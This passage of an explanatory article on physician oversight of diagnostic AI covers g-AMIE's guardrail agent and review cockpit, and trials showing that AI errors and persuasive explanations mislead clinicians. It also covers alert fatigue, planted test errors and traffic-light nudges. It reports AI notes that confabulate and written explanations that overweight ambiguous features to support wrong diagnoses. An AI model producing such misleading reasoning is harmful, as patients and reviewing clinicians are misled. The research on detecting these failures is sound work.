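It matters because the comparison table labels a diagnosis "both" when clinician and AI agree, and a physician will naturally treat that as independent confirmation. Suppose physicians miss the right diagnosis in 20 of 100 cases, and an AI working alone would propose it in 15 of those 20. If reading the physician's answer stops the AI from doing so half the time, it corrects only 7 or 8 of the errors. In the others, the physician now has a wrong answer and an apparent second opinion in its favour. (These figures are invented.)

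Software can prevent most of this. It can send the case to the model without the clinician's answer, save the model's analysis, and reveal it only after she has committed to her own. It can then request a comparison of the two separately. Withholding her answer does not help if her notes already contain her suspicions, as with the triage nurse who wrote "possible clot?" in the patient's file.

### g-AMIE: the AI interviews and the physician signs off

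In the Everett trial, the physician and the AI worked from the same finished case description. In Google's g-AMIE, the AI interviews the patient, and the physician sees the case afterwards. Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues (2025) call this asynchronous oversight in *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI*, because the physician can review a case hours after the interview. The name g-AMIE means "guardrailed AMIE", after an earlier Google system, AMIE, that interviewed patients and told them its conclusions directly.

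The AI interviews the patient by text in three phases. It first asks about the main complaint, earlier illnesses, medication and family history. Once it has enough information for a provisional list of diagnoses, it asks questions that could help distinguish between them. It then summarises the patient's answers, asks the patient to correct any mistakes, and explains that a physician will review the conversation.

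Throughout this process, the AI must not give individual medical advice, which Vedadi and colleagues define as a diagnosis for the patient or a recommendation of any test, treatment, referral or lifestyle change. If the woman with the cough asked whether she might have a clot, the AI would have to say it could not discuss specific possibilities yet.

A prompt alone might not enforce this rule, since developers train chatbots to be helpful, and worried patients ask for answers. So a second component, the guardrail agent, checks each reply before the patient sees it. If it finds individual advice, it rewrites the reply, up to three times per turn. The agent uses a language model with a detailed definition of advice and 11 labelled examples.

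People disagree about what counts as advice. Three medical students who labelled 1,309 turns from older conversations agreed on 80% of them. The guardrail agent's classifications were 96% accurate, but the reference labels came from the two students who agreed with each other most. In one borderline case from the later trial, g-AMIE told a patient that a more detailed log of blood pressure readings would be helpful.

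After the interview, the system writes a SOAP note, a format that doctors have used for decades:

- **Subjective:** what the patient reports, including symptoms, past illnesses, medication and allergies.
- **Objective:** measurements, examination findings and test results.
- **Assessment:** a ranked list of possible diagnoses with the reasons for each.
- **Plan:** tests, treatments, referrals and follow-up.

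The software writes the Subjective and Objective sections first, from the transcript. It then bases the Assessment and Plan on those sections and the transcript, and finally drafts a plain-language message to the patient. A schema fixes the headings and requires "N/A" where the conversation contained nothing relevant. Physicians already know this format for recording reasoning, and all ten outpatient physicians whom Google interviewed while designing the system preferred it.

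The physician reviews the case on a screen called the clinician cockpit. The transcript is on the left, the note is in the middle, and the draft message is on the right. She can edit the note and the message, then either send the message or ask for a follow-up consultation.

With the transcript beside the note, the clinician can check any statement against what the patient wrote. But she has to decide which statements to check, because the screen does not mark the doubtful ones. The guardrail agent checks only for advice given during the interview, not for errors in the note. g-AMIE therefore covers the drafting and the sign-off but not the preliminary audit between them.

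### The simulated trial of g-AMIE

Vedadi and colleagues tested the arrangement on 60 scenarios. Actors played the patient in each scenario three times, once with g-AMIE, once with an early-career physician, and once with a nurse practitioner or physician assistant, professions that often work under a physician's supervision in the United States. The human interviewers were also barred from giving advice, and they wrote the same kind of note and message as g-AMIE. Twenty experienced primary care physicians then reviewed the cases without knowing who had done the interview, and another 19 physicians rated the results.

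| Measure | g-AMIE | Nurse practitioners and physician assistants | Early-career physicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interview contained no individual advice | 90.0% | 91.7% | 71.7% |
| Leading diagnosis was correct | 81.7% | 63.3% | 53.3% |
| Reviewing physician accepted the message, with or without edits | 93.3% | 93.3% | 80.0% |
| Overall quality after review rated favourably | 68.3% | 43.3% | 35.0% |
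| Edits did not improve diagnostic quality | 93.3% | 83.3% | 80.0% |

The correct diagnosis appeared somewhere on g-AMIE's list in 91.7% of scenarios. A program built on Gemini 2.0 Flash, the same model g-AMIE uses, checked this by comparing each note with the scenario's known answer. That comparison is a fairly simple task for an AI judge, and the human raters also preferred g-AMIE's diagnoses.

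The comparison with the human interviewers is less informative than it appears in the table. The interviewers had no training for the format, which required them to type and banned them from saying what they thought was wrong with the patient. Vedadi and colleagues warn against treating the results as a measure of how well these professions perform in practice. They suggest that the ban may have been especially awkward for physicians, who are trained to tie each question to a possible diagnosis.

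Physicians spent about 40% less time reviewing a g-AMIE case than conducting a full consultation by text. The consultation times came from an earlier study of AMIE, so different cases or physicians could explain some of the difference. Typed consultations are also probably slower than spoken ones, so a clinic that replaced ordinary visits might save less time. Within the trial, physicians took slightly longer to review g-AMIE's cases than the human interviewers' cases, probably because g-AMIE's notes were longer. In interviews afterwards, physicians described editing the notes as mentally demanding.

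The high acceptance rate should also be interpreted with caution. Reviewing physicians could only send the message or request a follow-up, and several wanted other options, such as phoning the patient, ordering a test or arranging emergency care. Some might have intervened more often if they had had those options. The independent raters considered the physician's decision appropriate in only half of g-AMIE's cases. In another 43.3%, they thought the physician had not edited the message appropriately.

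### Why the edits seldom improved the diagnosis

The physicians' edits to g-AMIE's notes improved diagnostic quality in 4 of the 60 scenarios, left it unchanged in 43, and made it worse in 13 (21.7%).

One reason is that little was left to improve. The right diagnosis was already on the list in 55 scenarios, so a physician who changed the list had few chances to add it and many to weaken a good assessment. The human interviewers' notes started with more wrong diagnoses, and edits improved them more often, in 17% to 20% of scenarios. Vedadi and colleagues add that this pattern could partly be regression towards the mean, in which unusually good notes tend to get worse when somebody rewrites them and poor ones tend to get better.

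Physicians often edited g-AMIE's notes to shorten them, for example by deleting the justification for the list of diagnoses. This saves the next reader time but removes the evidence on rival explanations, which an independent rater may have wanted to see. The physicians were also writing for several audiences, including the patient, other clinicians and billing staff.

Some of the physicians' edits were useful even though they did not improve the diagnosis. Physicians corrected confabulations, statements that do not match the conversation. One note described cholecystitis as less likely because g-AMIE had missed the patient's pain in the upper right abdomen. Edits also improved the follow-up recommendations but tended to make the recommended tests worse.

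The physicians saw a finished assessment from the start, so the trial cannot separate the effect of their judgement from the effect of seeing that assessment. Google could have hidden the Assessment and Plan until the physician had read the transcript and written down her own leading diagnosis. That would have combined g-AMIE's interview with the clinician-first order, but it would have reduced the time saved.

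### Review in services with real patients

Studies that use actors as patients can't measure whether real patients get sicker while they wait for a physician to review their file. Vedadi and colleagues describe two services that use AI to interview real patients and arrange the review differently. At K Health, a virtual clinic, a chatbot takes the history and suggests diagnoses and treatments. A licensed clinician reads the transcript and then talks to the patient, and can ask questions that the chatbot missed. A physician reviews every prescription before it goes out.

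On the telehealth platform Alan, a chatbot called Mo answers patients while a general practitioner follows the conversation. The doctor must rate every reply within 15 minutes and can edit it or take over. The doctor later reviews the whole transcript and writes a summary for the patient. The service excludes high-risk conversations. Doctors can correct bad advice soon after the patient reads it, but one must be available whenever a patient is using the chatbot.

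g-AMIE removes that bottleneck at the price of delay. If the woman with the cough has a clot, an accurate note in a queue does her no good until somebody reads it. Taken literally, the ban on individual recommendations would even stop the AI from telling her to go to an emergency department. A clinic using this design would need an exception for emergencies or a way to move such cases to the front of the queue.

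### Evidence for each diagnosis instead of one recommendation

g-AMIE's note and the AI's opening answer in the Everett trial both rank the diagnoses. A system can also leave the ranking to the clinician. The computer scientist Tim Miller (a different Miller from the two who built QMR and ATTENDING) calls this approach "evaluative AI". The clinician considers several possible diagnoses, and the system sets out the evidence for and against each without recommending one. For the woman with the cough, a display of this kind might look as follows once the clinician has learned of the knee operation:

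| Finding | Pneumonia | Clot in the lung |
|---|---|---|
| Three days of cough | For | Weakly for |
| Pain on breathing in | For | For |
| Knee operation two weeks ago | Little bearing | Strongly for |
| Temperature | Not recorded; a high fever would be evidence for it | Not recorded; a normal reading would not exclude it |

The clinician can see that the pain does not help her choose, that the operation does, and that nobody has taken the temperature.

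A display without a recommendation also avoids part of the faithfulness problem. It is not presented as an explanation of how the AI reached an answer, so the clinician needs to know only whether the evidence is true and complete. Completeness remains a weak point, because an AI that leaves the operation out of the table can steer her towards a diagnosis of pneumonia without recommending it.

In *Intelligent Reasoning Cues* (2026), Sivaraman, Mason and colleagues tested a broader version of this idea on the treatment of sepsis, in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Doctors have to balance fluids, which raise blood pressure but in excess can collect in the lungs, against drugs that support blood pressure but can disturb the heart's rhythm. Guidelines don't specify the right balance for every patient, and earlier AI systems sometimes recommended nonsensical treatments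 or too little treatment for the sickest patients.

The researchers broke the AI's output into eight kinds of "reasoning cue", or pieces of information that could influence a decision. The cues included unusual features of the case, what other doctors had done, and a recommended plan. In one prototype, the physician first chose a treatment plan herself. The screen then showed the predicted risk that the patient would need a second-line drug under that plan, and how often doctors had chosen the same plan for similar patients. If she changed the plan, the numbers updated.

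Sivaraman and colleagues discussed the cues with six intensive-care teams, then asked 25 physicians to think aloud while they used the prototypes on complex cases. Some cues helped physicians resolve a contradiction in the data, for instance, while others led them to consider an alternative or prefer a particular plan. Physicians valued a cue when it concerned a part of the decision open to judgement, fitted what they were trying to do at that moment, and gave them new information.

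The last condition is hard to meet. Physicians often complain that predictive systems flag patients whose condition they already know about. An AI is usually most accurate on straightforward cases, where an expert needs it least.

Predictions for a chosen plan can also mislead. If doctors in the past gave a drug mainly to their sickest patients, a model trained on those records may associate the drug with bad outcomes that the illness caused. A physician comparing plans on the screen could mistake that association for an effect of the drug.

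### How junior and senior clinicians use the display

A display meant to prompt checking helps only if clinicians check. In *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot* (2026), Zhu, Sui and colleagues measured how much clinicians did so when using AICare, a system that predicts the risk of death within a year for patients with kidney failure and the risk of premature birth in pregnancy. AICare shows how the risk has changed from visit to visit, which findings contribute most to it, and how the patient compares with others. A language model adds a written summary.

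Sixteen clinicians in China, including nurses and medical students, each judged ten past cases, five with AICare and five with a plain summary of the same records. AICare reduced their reported mental workload from 47.5 to 41.6 on a 100-point scale and raised their confidence from 3.29 to 3.71 out of 5. Accuracy could be compared for only eight clinicians, and its rise from 62.5% to 72.5% was well within the range of chance.

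Confidence that rises without a clear gain in accuracy is a warning sign for any system that relies on clinicians to notice errors. In the Everett trial, too, at least 96% of physicians in each group agreed that the AI's recommendations had made them more confident in their diagnoses. The survey covered the whole session, so it does not show whether confidence also rose in the cases where their performance got worse.

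Screen recordings from 12 of Zhu and colleagues' participants showed a marked difference between nine senior clinicians and three juniors.

| Average for each clinician | Senior | Junior |
|---|---|---|
| Inspected a point on the risk curve | 2.13 times | 0.60 times |
| Compared past trends with the current state | 1.69 times | 0.40 times |
| Paged through the list of risk factors | 2.04 times | 0.93 times |
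| Time per case with AICare | 132 seconds | 75 seconds |
| Time per case without AICare | 114 seconds | 111 seconds |

Zhu and colleagues conclude that the seniors tested the AI's logic against the data, which they call "adversarial verification", while the juniors used the display as a framework for their own analysis. The differences in checking were statistically clear, but the changes in time were not.

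The juniors may instead have saved time by checking less. Their accuracy fell from 73% to 60% with AICare, while the seniors' rose from 56% to 80%. These percentages come from three juniors and five seniors, who each judged five cases in each condition, so the juniors' fall amounts to two judgements out of 15. That is far too little to show that AICare harmed them, but it is still a reason to measure the two groups separately, because an overall gain could hide a loss among the clinicians least able to spot a mistake.

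The interviews help explain what the seniors were looking for. They could question their own habits or the system's output only because the evidence was on the screen. One physician usually concentrated on albumin and potassium, but AICare's emphasis on sodium and a hormone prompted her to reconsider. Others found contradictions, such as a written summary that listed a digestive disease for a patient whose record showed none. A chief physician said that a doctor cannot trust a conclusion that defies clinical common sense.

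Several clinicians found the risk chart cluttered when it showed many measurements at once. The obstetricians wanted to see risks at particular weeks of pregnancy, because their protocols depend on them. One obstetrician found the written recommendations poorly suited to clinical practice.

### Chat compared with a fixed layout

Clinicians use most language models through a chat window, which is flexible but does little to prompt careful review. In *From Retrieving Information to Reasoning with AI* (2026), Rahdari, Shaikh and colleagues studied 12 clinicians who worked through complex written cases and discussed chat, visual layouts and voice. In the chat, clinicians described the case in detail but treated the model as a reference work. They scanned its answer, picked out one point that confirmed their view and moved on.

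Clinicians engaged more deeply when the model played a specialist and they addressed it with a formal clinical note, as they would when consulting a colleague. They also criticized the AI's reasoning more when it was laid out visually, because they could inspect and compare its parts quickly. They considered voice disruptive. The study had only 12 participants, mostly in their late twenties or thirties, so it is better evidence of how a display can fail than of how often displays fail.

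The Everett trial suggests that clinicians can benefit from a comparison without discussing it. In the clinician-first group, 14 physicians (a third) typed nothing beyond the required case and answers, compared with 11% of the AI-first group. All 14 still changed at least one answer after reading the AI's response.

Rahdari and colleagues also found that clinicians disliked probabilistic language and screens with several layers. This is awkward for a system that uses probabilities to decide what to flag. The system can give the reason for a flag in words, such as "recent surgery not recorded", and keep the numbers in the background. But if it hides the probabilities altogether, the clinician cannot tell a flag that is almost certainly right from one that is probably a false alarm.

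### Trust and the order of AI use

Zhu and colleagues also found that trust did not depend on the order in which clinicians met the AI. Those who began with AICare rated their trust in it at 5.19 out of 7, and those who began without it rated theirs at 5.18. However, each clinician did a block of five cases with the system and another block without it. No one wrote an answer and then saw the AI's opinion on the same patient, so the result does not apply to the two orders in the Everett trial.

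These ratings also came from clinicians, and patients may respond differently. The actors in the g-AMIE trial rated the AI above both groups of human interviewers for putting them at ease, listening and showing empathy. Vedadi and colleagues attribute this partly to the AI's longer replies, which repeatedly expressed understanding, while the clinicians typed short ones. Actors have no illness to worry about, and clinicians can't convey as much by typing as they can in person.

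The actors' ratings cannot show whether patients care if the doctor or the AI makes the diagnosis first, because a physician reviewed the case after the interview in every group. The Everett trial involved no patients. To find out, researchers would have to tell some patients that a doctor had reached a diagnosis before the AI checked it, and tell others that the AI had drafted the diagnosis and a doctor had approved it. They would also need to keep the diagnosis and the wording of the message the same, since the g-AMIE ratings suggest that patients' opinions depend heavily on how the message is written.

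## When the AI is wrong, silent or too noisy

A clinician can trust an AI and still catch its mistakes, or distrust it and miss them, so ratings of trust are a poor guide to how well review works. Review can fail in three different ways. Take the 58-year-old woman with a cough, whose reasoning record wrongly counts "no recent surgery" as evidence against a clot in the lung:

- The clinician reads the statement, finds it plausible and accepts the AI's diagnosis of pneumonia.
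- The audit misses the statement, and the clinician takes the absence of a flag to mean that the software has checked it.
- The audit flags the statement, but it is the fifteenth flag of the morning. The other fourteen concerned trivial gaps, so the clinician closes this one unread.

Fixing one failure can worsen another. If a hospital lowers its threshold for flags, fewer errors go unflagged, but clinicians have more flags to dismiss.

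### Wrong advice and trained physicians

Ihsan Qazi and colleagues in Pakistan tested how much incorrect advice influences doctors who know that language models make mistakes. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes their randomized trial of 44 physicians in mid-2025. All had taken a 20-hour course on language models that included how to evaluate the output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations if they wished. Half got error-free recommendations. For the other half, the researchers planted errors in the recommendations for three of the six cases.

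| | Error-free advice | Errors in three of six cases | Raw gap | Adjusted gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | 11.6 points | 14.0 points |
| Leading diagnosis correct | 90.5% | 76.1% | 14.4 points | 18.3 points |

The raw gap is one group's average score minus the other's. The adjusted gap comes from a statistical model that accounts for other differences between the groups. For the reasoning score, the preprint reports a 95% confidence interval of 8.3 to 19.7 points for the adjusted gap. Both gaps are averages over all six cases. If the planted errors had no effect on the three cases without them, the raw gap on the other three would be about 23 points. The averages also include physicians who never looked at the advice, since only about 70% in each group consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

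Neither training nor the freedom to ignore the AI was enough to protect these physicians. But the trial had no group without AI, so it cannot show that faulty advice was worse than no advice. The comparison group had correct help in all six cases, while the other group had it in only three. The gap between them therefore combines the help the second group missed with the harm from wrong answers. The trial also had no untrained group, so the course may have reduced the harm without preventing it.

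### Whether explanations expose errors

A reasoning record is supposed to let clinicians see why the AI chose a diagnosis and spot bad reasons. Sarah Jabbour and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested that idea in a 2023 *JAMA* study. They showed hospital clinicians nine written cases of acute respiratory failure, with chest X-rays and an AI model's predictions. *The Hospitalist* reports that 226 clinicians also saw image-based explanations of the predictions and 231 did not.

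Clinicians were right about 73% of the time at baseline. Inside Precision Medicine's *Clinicians struggle to spot biases in AI diagnostic model despite explanatory data* reports that a sound model raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points without explanations and 4.4 points with them. Biased versions of the model, which the researchers built to rely on irrelevant information, significantly lowered the clinicians' accuracy, even when the explanations showed what the model was relying on. In University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, Jabbour said that a clinician has to understand both the explanation and what it communicates.

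Image explanations also added little in a smaller experiment. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a review, describes 35 neurosurgeons who each read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% when they saw the AI's prediction, and to 88.5% when they also saw an explanation. That last gain of 0.8 percentage points could easily be due to chance.

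Language models explain their answers in prose, which is easier to understand than a coloured patch on a scan and perhaps more persuasive. *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025; published in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026) compared the two. In one experiment, 623 lay people judged whether photographs showed a melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, or a harmless mole. The AI was right on 10 of each person's 12 images. Some people saw only its answer and confidence, while others also saw a heat map, similar images, or a paragraph written by GPT-4V, an older OpenAI model.

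| What lay people saw | Change in accuracy when the AI was right | Change when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Answer and confidence only | +8.6 points | −14.6 points |
| With a heat map | +9.5 points | −15.3 points |
| With similar images | +10.9 points | −17.0 points |
| With a written explanation | +13.4 points | −21.1 points |

*The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* (Zewe) reports that written explanations made people follow the AI more, whether or not it was right. People were also more confident in their wrong answers when a language model had explained them.

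These explanations seldom included invented features. They presented ambiguous or partly present features as evidence for the AI's answer. For example, one explanation cited the asymmetry of a harmless mole as a sign of melanoma. An audit that checked each claim against the image might well pass that one, because the mole really was asymmetric, even though the explanation gave the asymmetry too much weight.

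In a second experiment, 153 primary care physicians named skin diseases from photographs, a much harder task. Wrong advice hardly changed their accuracy, whichever explanation came with it. Xu and colleagues conclude that physicians test an explanation against what they already know, while lay people use it to form their opinion. The researchers also gave the task to 320 medical students. The students followed the AI more than the physicians did, whether it was right or wrong, which supports the idea that expertise protects against wrong advice.

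However, the physicians named only 11.5% of the diseases correctly without AI, so there were few correct answers that wrong advice could have changed. The result is therefore weak evidence that doctors would resist wrong advice in a case they could have solved alone, as most physicians in Qazi's trial presumably could have.

Written explanations did have one benefit for the physicians, whose confidence matched their accuracy better than it did without AI (a correlation of 0.49 compared with 0.08). This benefit persisted when the AI was wrong. Of the four displays, the written explanation helped their accuracy least, though the differences were not statistically clear.

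### The format of the explanation

A ranked list of diagnoses may be worse than no explanation. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026), 101 US radiologists each reviewed 20 short cases with scans. A control group worked without AI. The others received GPT-4's diagnosis alone, a ranked list of five diagnoses with a short justification for each, or one diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

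| Format | Accuracy compared with no AI | Followed the AI when it was right | Followed the AI when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis alone | +5.0 points (not significant) | 81% to 90% | 25% to 31% |
| Ranked list of five | +2.5 points (not significant) | 75% to 88% | 63% to 80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | +12.2 points | 91% to 94% | 30% |

The ranges cover both correct and incorrect explanations. For the ranked list, "followed" means the radiologist gave the AI's first choice.

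Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning helps physicians identify and correct the AI's errors. This is true compared with the ranked list, but radiologists who saw only a diagnosis rejected wrong answers about as often. The advantage of step-by-step reasoning over a bare diagnosis came mostly from radiologists accepting more of the correct answers and from GPT-4 being right more often, in 80% of cases when it reasoned in steps compared with 75% when it did not.

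GPT-4 also made different mistakes in each format, so the groups did not see the same wrong answers. It was wrong in 4 cases with step-by-step reasoning, 5 with a bare diagnosis and 7 in the first choice of the ranked list. A few unusually convincing errors could largely explain the 63% to 80% figures. Step-by-step reasoning had no significant advantage when the researchers kept only the cases that GPT-4 got right in every format or wrong in every format.

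Even so, the ranked list needs more testing, because a differential diagnosis is central to most reasoning records. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five diseases looks complete, so the reader stops looking for a sixth. In one case, a woman's cancer had spread from a melanoma in her eye. The step-by-step version identified the melanoma, while the ranked list put "metastatic carcinoma" first and omitted melanoma. A designer could add the question "What else might explain the findings?" to each list, but the clinician would still have to think of the answer.

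### Errors that no flag marks

The physicians in Qazi's trial saw no on-screen warning of which recommendations were faulty. In the workflow, a clinician sees such errors after an audit has run, which gives her a reason to relax. That reason is partly sound, because in the earlier invented example of 1,000 drafts with 100 errors, only about 2.5% of the drafts that passed the audit were wrong. A clinician with limited time should read the drafts that passed less closely than the flagged ones.

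The danger is that she reads them much less closely than the audit's accuracy justifies. Suppose that without an audit she reads every draft with the same care and catches half of the 100 errors, so 50 remain. With an audit, she catches 90% of the errors in flagged drafts but only 10% of those in unflagged ones. (These rates are invented too.)

| Errors the audit flags | Missed in flagged drafts | Missed in unflagged drafts | Total missed |
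|---|---|---|---|
| No audit | – | – | 50 |
| 80 of 100 | 8 | 18 | 26 |
| 50 of 100 | 5 | 45 | 50 |
| 40 of 100 | 4 | 54 | 58 |

With these rates, an audit that finds fewer than half of the errors leaves patients worse off than no audit. A hospital therefore needs to know both how many errors the software catches and how its clinicians read unflagged drafts.

Unflagged errors are harder to find when they are rare, and the best evidence comes from breast screening. In an experiment reported in 2013, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's normal screening work over nine months. Cancer is rare in screening, and the added cases were too few to change that noticeably. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. When six radiologists later read the same 100 cases in a session where half the images showed cancer, they missed 12%.

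The images were identical, so the difference came from the conditions of reading. The researchers attributed it to how rarely the radiologists expected to find anything. Reading a paragraph about a patient differs from searching an image, but a clinician who has seen 200 sound drafts in a row has a similar reason to expect the next one to be sound.

A better AI still means fewer missed errors overall. If the AI's error rate fell from 10% to 1% and the reviewer's miss rate rose from 12% to 30%, missed errors would fall from 12 to 3 per 1,000 drafts. But the reviewer would catch only 7 errors instead of 88, while reading nearly as much.

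This also affects how to interpret Qazi's trial. Half of the recommendations in the affected group were faulty, far more than a hospital would tolerate, and a physician who noticed one error had reason to look for others. Clinicians who rarely see an error may be less watchful. But no patient was at risk in the trial, so the physicians may have worked less carefully than in a clinic.

### When there are too many flags

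Hospitals learned about excessive warnings from older rule-based alerts. In 2006, van der Sijs and colleagues reviewed studies of drug safety alerts in electronic prescribing systems and found that clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of them. Overriding an alert is often the right decision. For example, a patient may have taken two interacting drugs together for years under close monitoring, so the doctor learns nothing new from the alert. The harm comes when clinicians get used to dismissing alerts and miss an important one because it looks much like the others.

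The number of flags therefore affects how many errors a clinician catches from each one. Suppose an audit of the 1,000 drafts produces 215 flags that cover 80 errors, and the clinician examines 90% of the flags properly. She catches 72 errors. The hospital then lowers the threshold, and 500 flags now cover 95 errors. If the extra work means that she examines only 60% of them properly, she catches 57. The audit looks more sensitive in a test of the software, and more errors reach patients. (All the figures for her reading and for the lower threshold are invented.)

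Clinicians may also stop using an AI whose advice is good. *Prospective evaluation of a large language model clinical decision support system* (2026) followed SHAKED, a system built on several language models, for four weeks in the emergency department of a large hospital. Yesil (2026) gives the main figures in *Doctors Stop Using ED AI As Shifts Progress*. The study covered 1,138 patients in two parallel units, one with SHAKED and one without. Expert reviewers judged 99 of 100 sampled outputs clinically appropriate, and the researchers found no adverse events.

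Even so, use fell from 68% to 30% over the four weeks. It also fell within shifts. Each additional hour on duty cut the odds that a physician would open the software by 28% (95% confidence interval 17% to 38%). At that rate, a physician who opened SHAKED for half of her patients at the start of a shift would open it for about a fifth four hours later.

Yesil blames fatigue, but the figures fit other explanations. Physicians may have been busier later in their shifts, or they may have learned which cases SHAKED helped with. Their odds of using it were about three times as high for radiology consultations, which suggests that they were choosing when to use it and not simply giving up. Patients in both units stayed an average of 4.9 hours, so the software did not save measurable time.

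The decline in SHAKED's use shows that accurate advice may not hold clinicians' attention. It doesn't measure how often physicians ignored flags, because they could choose whether to open the tool. A review step that depends on a voluntary click would probably be weakest at the end of a long shift, when clinicians are also more likely to make mistakes.

### Making the clinician answer first

One remedy is cognitive forcing, a design that makes it harder to accept the AI's answer without thinking. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested three versions in *To Trust or to Think* (2021). Their online participants chose ingredient swaps to reduce the carbohydrates in a meal, with help from a simulated AI that was sometimes wrong. Some participants had to answer before they saw the AI's suggestion, some saw it only if they asked, and some had to wait for it.

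As a group, these designs reduced acceptance of wrong suggestions compared with showing the suggestion and an explanation. But participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced it most. The benefit was greater for people who enjoy effortful thinking. Choosing ingredients is very different from diagnosing patients, but clinicians with a full waiting room could easily dislike these designs even more.

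Xu and colleagues randomly assigned physicians to see the AI's suggestion before or after giving their own first answer. They counted participants as deferential if they were never right when the AI was wrong. With written explanations, the share of deferential physicians was 19 percentage points higher among those who saw the AI's suggestion first. In Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, Xu considers this a weak point in physicians' resistance to bad advice. He and his colleagues recommend that clinicians commit to a diagnosis before seeing the AI's.

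The evidence for that recommendation is mixed. The measure of deference includes physicians who would have got those images wrong without AI, so it combines deference with lack of knowledge. It also depends on only two or three wrong predictions per physician. As in the Everett trial, the two groups' overall accuracy did not clearly differ after both had seen the AI's suggestion and given their second answer. Spitzer and colleagues cite contrary research, in which diagnostic suggestions helped physicians only if they came before the physicians had formed their own hypotheses.

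To save time, a hospital could require a first answer only for flagged cases, where the AI is more often wrong, but this would not help catch errors the audit missed. Also requiring one for a random share of unflagged cases would be a compromise.

### Planted test cases

The breast-screening experiment suggests another remedy. The researchers mixed cases with known answers into the radiologists' ordinary work to measure how many cancers they missed. Airport security software similarly inserts images of weapons into X-rays of passengers' bags. A hospital could plant known errors in some of the AI's drafts, record whether clinicians caught them, and reveal each error before it could affect a patient.

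The main benefit of planting errors is that a hospital can estimate c, the share of errors that a review catches, which is used in the cost formula for flags. Ordinary records cannot provide c because nobody knows about the errors that everyone missed. If clinicians catch 35 of 50 planted errors, c is about 70%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 56% to 81%. Planting errors in both flagged and unflagged drafts would also show how much less carefully clinicians read the unflagged ones.

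Planted errors may also keep clinicians alert by making errors less rare. In the earlier example, the audit passed 785 drafts with 20 real errors, so planting another 20 would double the number a clinician could find. It is uncertain whether this would be enough, because the radiologists missed fewer cancers when half of the images showed one, and no hospital could plant errors in half of its drafts.

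Planting errors has drawbacks. Clinicians spend time on problems that do not exist and may resent the tests. If the software that withdraws planted errors fails, one could reach a patient, so a hospital would have to keep them out of live orders. The planted errors must also resemble the AI's real ones, which is difficult when the real error is giving too much weight to a true finding, as with the lopsided mole. An error like a tenfold overdose is easier to invent, but clinicians can also catch it easily.

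### A traffic light for AI advice

In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) have since tested a remedy similar to the workflow's flagging step. They randomized 72 physicians with AI training into two groups. Each physician evaluated six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations, three of which contained deliberate, clinically significant errors. Unlike in the earlier trial, both groups received the same faulty advice, but only one received the nudge, a small change to the display that steers attention without restricting choices.

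The nudge had two parts. The top of the panel showed how accurate ChatGPT had been on standard medical tests, to remind physicians that it makes mistakes. Below that, each recommendation had a numerical rating and a coloured light. Three language models (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1) had each rated their confidence in the recommendation, and the average set the colour. The trial's registry entry at ClinicalTrials.Veeva gives the rule:

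- Red if the average was below ChatGPT's accuracy on the standard tests.
- Orange if it was above that accuracy but below 100%.
- Green only if it was 100%, and even then the usual safety warning stayed on the screen.

Suppose ChatGPT's test accuracy was 90%. Ratings of 95, 90 and 70 would average 85 and produce a red light, while ratings of 100, 95 and 90 would average 95 and produce an orange one. Oddly, if ChatGPT had done worse on the tests, the threshold would have been lower and the same ratings would have produced fewer red lights.

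Physicians with the nudge scored 7.6 percentage points higher for diagnostic reasoning than those who saw the recommendations alone (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). This is an average over all six cases, and the abstract does not separate the cases with correct advice from those with errors. The average could reflect a gain of 15.2 points on the faulty cases and no change on the sound ones. It could also reflect a gain of 20 points on the faulty cases and a loss of 4.8 on the sound ones, if red and orange lights led physicians to reject good advice. A hospital where the AI is usually right would benefit much less from the second pattern, which would lower the average score if fewer than about 19% of the recommendations were wrong.

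The trial also cannot separate the effects of the nudge's two parts. The test accuracy was a general reminder, but the lights gave physicians new information about each case, in effect a preliminary audit by three models. The improvement may therefore have come more from the audit's content than from any change in how physicians think.

That audit was probably easier than it would be in a clinic, because the researchers had written the errors into the recommendations and GPT-5.1 was not rating its own mistakes. When ChatGPT makes an error itself, the same model is one of the three raters, and the other two may share the gap in knowledge that caused it. The wrong answer could then get an orange or even a green light.

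Every recommendation had a colour, so physicians never had to interpret the absence of a flag, and the criteria for green were strict. But this means clinicians see a colour in every case, and if it is usually orange, they may stop noticing it. A single session of about 75 minutes is too short to detect that, since physicians' use of SHAKED took four weeks to fall by more than half.

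## An AI that audits clinicians' notes during live consultations

Qazi's traffic light guided physicians through written cases in a single session. Clinicians at Penda Health, a private network of 16 primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, have used a similar one with real patients since January 2025. Their tool, AI Consult, audits the clinician's own notes and plan, as the critiquing programs of the 1980s did. Clinical officers, who train for three years and complete a one-year internship, lead most consultations and often have no senior colleague to ask.

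### When AI Consult runs and what it reads

Penda had already tried two other designs. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes a set of decision trees that reminded clinicians of the guidelines for some common conditions. Adherence to those guidelines rose from 40% to over 90% within a year, but the decision trees covered only a small part of the conditions seen in a clinic. The first version of AI Consult, from February 2024, used a language model and could give feedback on anything, but clinicians had to click a button to request it and did so in only about 60% of visits.

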